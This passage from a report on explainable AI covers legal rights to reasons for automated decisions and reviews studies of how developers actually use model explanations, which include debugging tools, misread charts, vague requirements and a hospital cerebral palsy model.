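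An incomplete reason can also mislead someone who contests a decision. The family that was refused public housing might prove that the agency had overvalued its assets and still lose because of the home. People therefore need to know every reason that would be enough on its own to refuse them, or at least that there are other reasons.

A demand for reasons can also help by making officials look at the case again. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-scoring tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the results because the computer had produced them. An official who has to explain a decision to the family may find that she can't. This helps only if she has the time to look into the decision and the authority to change it.

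None of these studies followed real applicants to see how many overturned a refusal after receiving an explanation, so the size of the benefit is unknown. CK's experience suggests that enforcing the right can be slow, and few people would pursue a long case over a phone contract. She won in Austria in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining what the company had to tell her.

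The ruling may also help people who never go to court. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to tell its members what the ruling meant for credit scoring. If lenders and agencies change their standard letters as a result, other applicants will get better reasons when they are refused.

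## What the demand for explanations did to developers

A lender that wants to send better refusal letters needs developers to build software that produces the reasons. Companies were asking for explanations well before the recent rulings, and by 2020 researchers had begun to study how developers used those explanations.

### Explanations that stayed inside the company

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. The rest described how their organisations had used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that develops good practice for AI, and about half were universities or other non-profits.

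The main users of explanations turned out to be the engineers who had built the models. They mostly looked at feature attributions, usually Shapley values, to check a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues give eight examples of explanations in use. Five were for engineers, three were for staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none were for the people the decisions affected.

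One company helped financial institutions explain their credit models. Risk analysts read the Shapley values before launch to make sure the model relied on the same inputs a person would. Loan officers could also see the values, and the company hoped to show them to applicants eventually but had not yet done so. An applicant would have read something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age", which few lenders would want to tell them.

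A company working on car insurance wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was too slow to be practical, and many of the customers it identified were outliers who influenced everyone's premium, so they didn't help explain any particular driver's premium.

Other organisations kept explanations from the public for their own reasons. Three mentioned privacy. Some had a specialist check each explanation before users saw it, because the explanations often contradicted what specialists believed. Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations lacked a way of deciding why they wanted an explanation.

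Some of the work seemed to be for show. One research scientist felt that "higher-ups" had marketed explainability strongly and that it sometimes became a "checkbox". Another company's clients wanted scores for explainability, fairness and robustness, so it developed an explainability score, which clients could put in a report without reading any explanations.

The interviews took place about seven years ago. Most of the organisations using explanations had joined a group devoted to responsible AI, so other companies had probably done even less for the people affected by their models.

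### Charts that data scientists misread

If explanations are mainly for engineers, they can improve a system only when engineers understand them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether data scientists do. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, and built six of those problems into an exercise. It used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Eleven data scientists then examined the model while the researchers watched. Five used SHAP, and six used an interpretable model like the one Caruana's team had built for pneumonia.

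| Problem in the exercise | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the high earners had their age replaced by 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| The data were too old for a model in use today | 10 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two inputs recorded the same facts about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

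Participants noticed an average of only 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing one. One problem was false ages in the data, which made the model predict high incomes at exactly 38, and the charts showed a spike there. One participant was not sure why, "but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

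Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, using the same data and tools. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs seemed the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but they were not significantly less willing to put it into use or more likely to mention a suspicion. About two thirds of all participants thought the model was ready. For each kind of chart, fewer than 6% could say accurately what the scores meant.

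When the researchers asked participants how they would persuade a customer to accept the model, some relied on the charts. Someone who did not understand a chart could therefore present it to a customer as evidence.

Everyone in the study had an explanation tool, so the study can't show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one. Survey participants also could not run their own checks on the data. Those with more machine learning experience were less willing to deploy the model. People who had the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than people who had SHAP, which gives some support to Rudin's preference for such models.

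By contrast, several practitioners interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) distrusted the explanations these tools gave because they did not always make sense. One preferred an interpretable model for an application that had to satisfy regulators. Only one of the 42 interviewees reported using explanations in a working product to make it more trustworthy.

### What researchers and practitioners reported in 2026

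Moshkovitz and colleagues, who argued in 2026 that research on explanation needs better foundations, collected newer evidence in two ways. First, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, while 11% defined explainability formally and 11% included a user study.

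The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That 12% error rate is slightly higher than the 11% share of papers with a user study, so the 11% is only a rough figure. It does fit the earlier counts of how seldom researchers test explanations on people. Many of the papers studied the inner workings of neural networks, and a user study may be unnecessary when a method is meant only to help scientists understand a network.

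Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people who had used post-hoc explanations to describe a recent project. They received 34 replies. People could choose more than one answer, and these are some of the results:

| Answer | People (of 34) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in data | 20 | 58.8% |
| Wanted to increase trust | 20 | 58.8% |
| Wanted to find faults in the model or improve it | 18 | 52.9% |
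| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 | 8.8% |
| Chose a method that was easy to use or well documented | 18 | 52.9% |
| Chose a popular method | 16 | 47.1% |
| Chose a method backed by rigorous research | 10 | 29.4% |
| Checked the explanations with a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 | 44.1% |
| Found the method at least moderately helpful | 26 | 76.5% |

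Twenty people wanted to increase trust, but only four in the whole group ran a user study to check whether their explanations were correct. Some may have measured trust separately, since the question was only about correctness. Eight people did not check correctness at all, and five of them assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Explanations accepted for that reason are unlikely to reveal a fault nobody expected.

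About three quarters found the tools at least moderately helpful, although nearly half did not know how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked the tools may have been more likely to reply. They also cite evidence from Kaur and colleagues that people can be enthusiastic about tools they misread. Nine other people, who had used only interpretable models, were more positive. Seven said the models had helped significantly and two said moderately.

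Other interviews suggest that this group is not alone in finding explanations hard to judge. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) found the same difficulty among practitioners who work on language software, who also disagreed about what explainability meant.

### How much of the work comes from the law

Only three of the 34 people named regulation as a goal, which seems to contradict the view that law drives work on explanation. If they had been a random sample of everyone who uses these methods, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 2% to 24%, so even this small sample would make it very unlikely that most users were working to satisfy regulators.

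But 24 of the 34 worked at universities, where researchers seldom have to satisfy a financial regulator, and only six worked in industry. The published results do not give the employers of the three people who named regulation, but if all three worked in industry, they would make up half of the industry group.

The law can also influence developers without their mentioning it. A compliance department may ask for explanations, and the developer who builds them may think the goal is trust. A company under strict rules may decide against post-hoc explanations, like the practitioner who preferred an interpretable model. The 8.8% would not include someone who used only interpretable models for that reason.

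Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues that regulation required every model to pass an internal audit before use. They wanted explanations to help with this, for example by showing whether a small change in an input caused an unexpectedly large change in the output. A model can fail that test, so the test is more than paperwork. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), a small interview study, practitioners in safety-critical industries also said that a lack of explanations complicated compliance. They were discussing AI tools that help engineers write specifications, and among other improvements, they needed a way to trace a tool's output to its sources.

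The survey therefore gives reason to doubt that most academic work on explanation responds to the law, but it provides very little information about banks.

### Requests too vague to build

Developers who have to satisfy a client or regulator may start with an instruction such as "the system must be explainable", which is no more specific than many of the policies Nannini and colleagues reviewed. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that teams often improvise their requirements. Developers interpret a requirement inconsistently and nobody can test the result if it has too little detail, but too much detail may make it impossible to meet.

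For the loan officer's screen, a bank could instead write a requirement that a developer can build and a tester can check: "When an officer opens a refused application, she can change any input and see the new score within two seconds."

Asking users what they want does not always help developers. Obaidi and colleagues cite research on a "why-not mentality", in which people say yes to an explanation because they do not think of its drawbacks. A company could hear from nearly all its customers that they want explanations, then build explanations that those customers never open.

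To help teams write better requirements, Obaidi and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed three developers and surveyed 20 practitioners. They wrote a guideline listing ten qualities of a good requirement and built a tool that uses a language model to help draft and check requirements. Six requirements engineers took 23.5% less time with the tool. Eighteen developers compared the requirements written with the tool to ones written by hand, and found no significant difference in quality or in how easy they would be to implement.

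With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference in quality. It also evaluated the requirements, not the finished explanations, so it does not show that users would benefit. The tool sensibly allows for requirements that change the system so that the explanation is unnecessary. A client who insists on explanations may never consider that option.

Developers find it harder to explain a system when their audiences want different things from the explanation. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman writes that engineers want explanations to give them more control over a system and improve its performance, while policymakers want them to protect against bias and give the people affected some say. Newman finds that the engineers' needs usually come first. Newman also cites interviews with 20 designers and related staff at IBM, who had to weigh explanations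 against protecting proprietary data and keeping products easy to use.

These demands can conflict within a single product. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a fraud detector that handles about 4.2 million payments a day. Compliance officers need a tamper-evident record that lets them reconstruct why the system blocked a given payment. Fraud analysts need a short list of the main factors so they can quickly overrule a mistake. The system has 200 milliseconds to prepare the data, score the payment and explain the result.

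At the stated accuracy, the detector would flag roughly 3,900 payments a day, and explaining only those would avoid about 99.9% of the work. But a short list of factors would not give the compliance officer a full record, so the developers would have to build two kinds of explanation.

A developer under this pressure can choose among many methods. The 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mentioned feature attribution 24 times and named 16 different techniques. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that developers have little interest in explanations that cast doubt on their own systems. If an auditor asks for an explanation but can't judge its quality, the easiest response is to install a popular package and attach a chart. The conditions for this are clearly common, but the best direct evidence that developers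 do it is still one scientist's remark about a checkbox, and none of these studies measured how often it happens.

### A hospital team that guessed wrong

A Norwegian team put a great deal of effort into explanations before finding out what its users needed. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed the project for 18 months. The team's model estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists can usually diagnose the disorder with confidence only between the ages of one and two. Researchers had collected 557 videos over 17 years to develop the model, and the developers feared that clinicians would reject it unless it came with explanations.

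The team tried established explanation methods, but none produced an explanation that satisfied the clinicians. They also asked the clinicians what they wanted and showed them mock-ups, but the clinicians had never used such a system and could not say. So the team tested the model in the clinic without any explanations to see what the clinicians would ask. One researcher spent 73 hours there observing examinations. The clinicians saw each prediction only after they had decided on the baby's further treatment.

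The model's assessment of the first baby matched the clinicians', and they hardly reacted. They were slightly worried about the second baby, but the model put the risk at 1%. One specialist asked whether she could see what in the video had led to that estimate. Around the same time, the developers watched three clinicians disagree about another baby. One clinician replayed a ten-second clip until the other two saw what she had noticed.

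This gave the developers the idea for a simple graph of the model's estimate for each five seconds of video. For the third baby, the overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed that part and saw a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but on its own is usually a coincidence. They could judge for themselves whether the model had detected anything important.

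The hardest case was the eighth baby. The model put the risk of cerebral palsy at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist watched the video again, wondering what she had missed, and did a further assessment of the baby's movements. The baby did not do very well on it. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to watch the child more closely.

One of the developers concluded, "It is not XAI that has convinced our clinicians, it is just the output." Whether that is right depends on what counts as an explanation. The graph shows which part of the video raised the score, but it does not show how the model works. Like the highlighted path in the maze experiments, the graph gave people something they could check by eye.

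The developers later realised why they had guessed wrong. They felt responsible for the model's predictions and wanted to know which patterns it had found, so they assumed the clinicians wanted the same. Miller and his colleagues had warned of this mistake in 2017.

The study is better evidence about what the clinicians found useful than about whether they should have trusted the model. It involved nine babies and three clinicians at one hospital, and it did not establish whether the model or the clinicians were right about the eighth baby. About nine in ten babies in the screening programme do not have cerebral palsy, so even a model that always predicted low risk would have agreed with the clinicians most of the time.

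### Finding faults

Developers report the clearest benefits when they use explanations to find faults. One company that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed was building software to recognise drivers' facial expressions. Its engineers used heatmaps, a kind of saliency map, to find out why the software detected smiles that were not there. A heatmap also showed that a model meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. That model could have scored well in tests and then failed on a driver who raised his cheeks without smiling.

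The method was hard to use on a large scale. Engineers could look through the heatmaps for one video, but not for 100 million frames. They learned almost nothing from averaging the heatmaps, so someone still had to pick which videos to examine.

Debugging avoids part of the problem of checking explanations, because engineers can test the model themselves. If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on the wrong part of the face, an engineer can collect pictures of raised cheeks without smiles and test it, losing only an afternoon if the heatmap was misleading. A loan applicant cannot rerun the model and may lose a year by acting on a misleading explanation. This may be why so many people in the 2026 survey found explanations useful without knowing how to judge their quality.

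Developers still need to compare explanations with simpler tools. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, the method Anthropic used to find features inside Claude, steered a model's behaviour less well than simpler techniques. They want researchers to say what an explanation should help someone do, then test whether it does. In their checklist for new papers, they give "helps trust" as an example of a claim that is too vague.

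It is hard to say how much of the benefit to engineers came from the public demand for explanations, because engineers wanted explanation tools anyway. MYCIN's first explanation command, for example, was for debugging. The demand probably brought more money and better software, including the free toolkits that large companies released in 2019. But lawmakers and ethics committees mostly wanted explanations for the people using AI systems or affected by them, and in these studies those people gained much less than engineers did.
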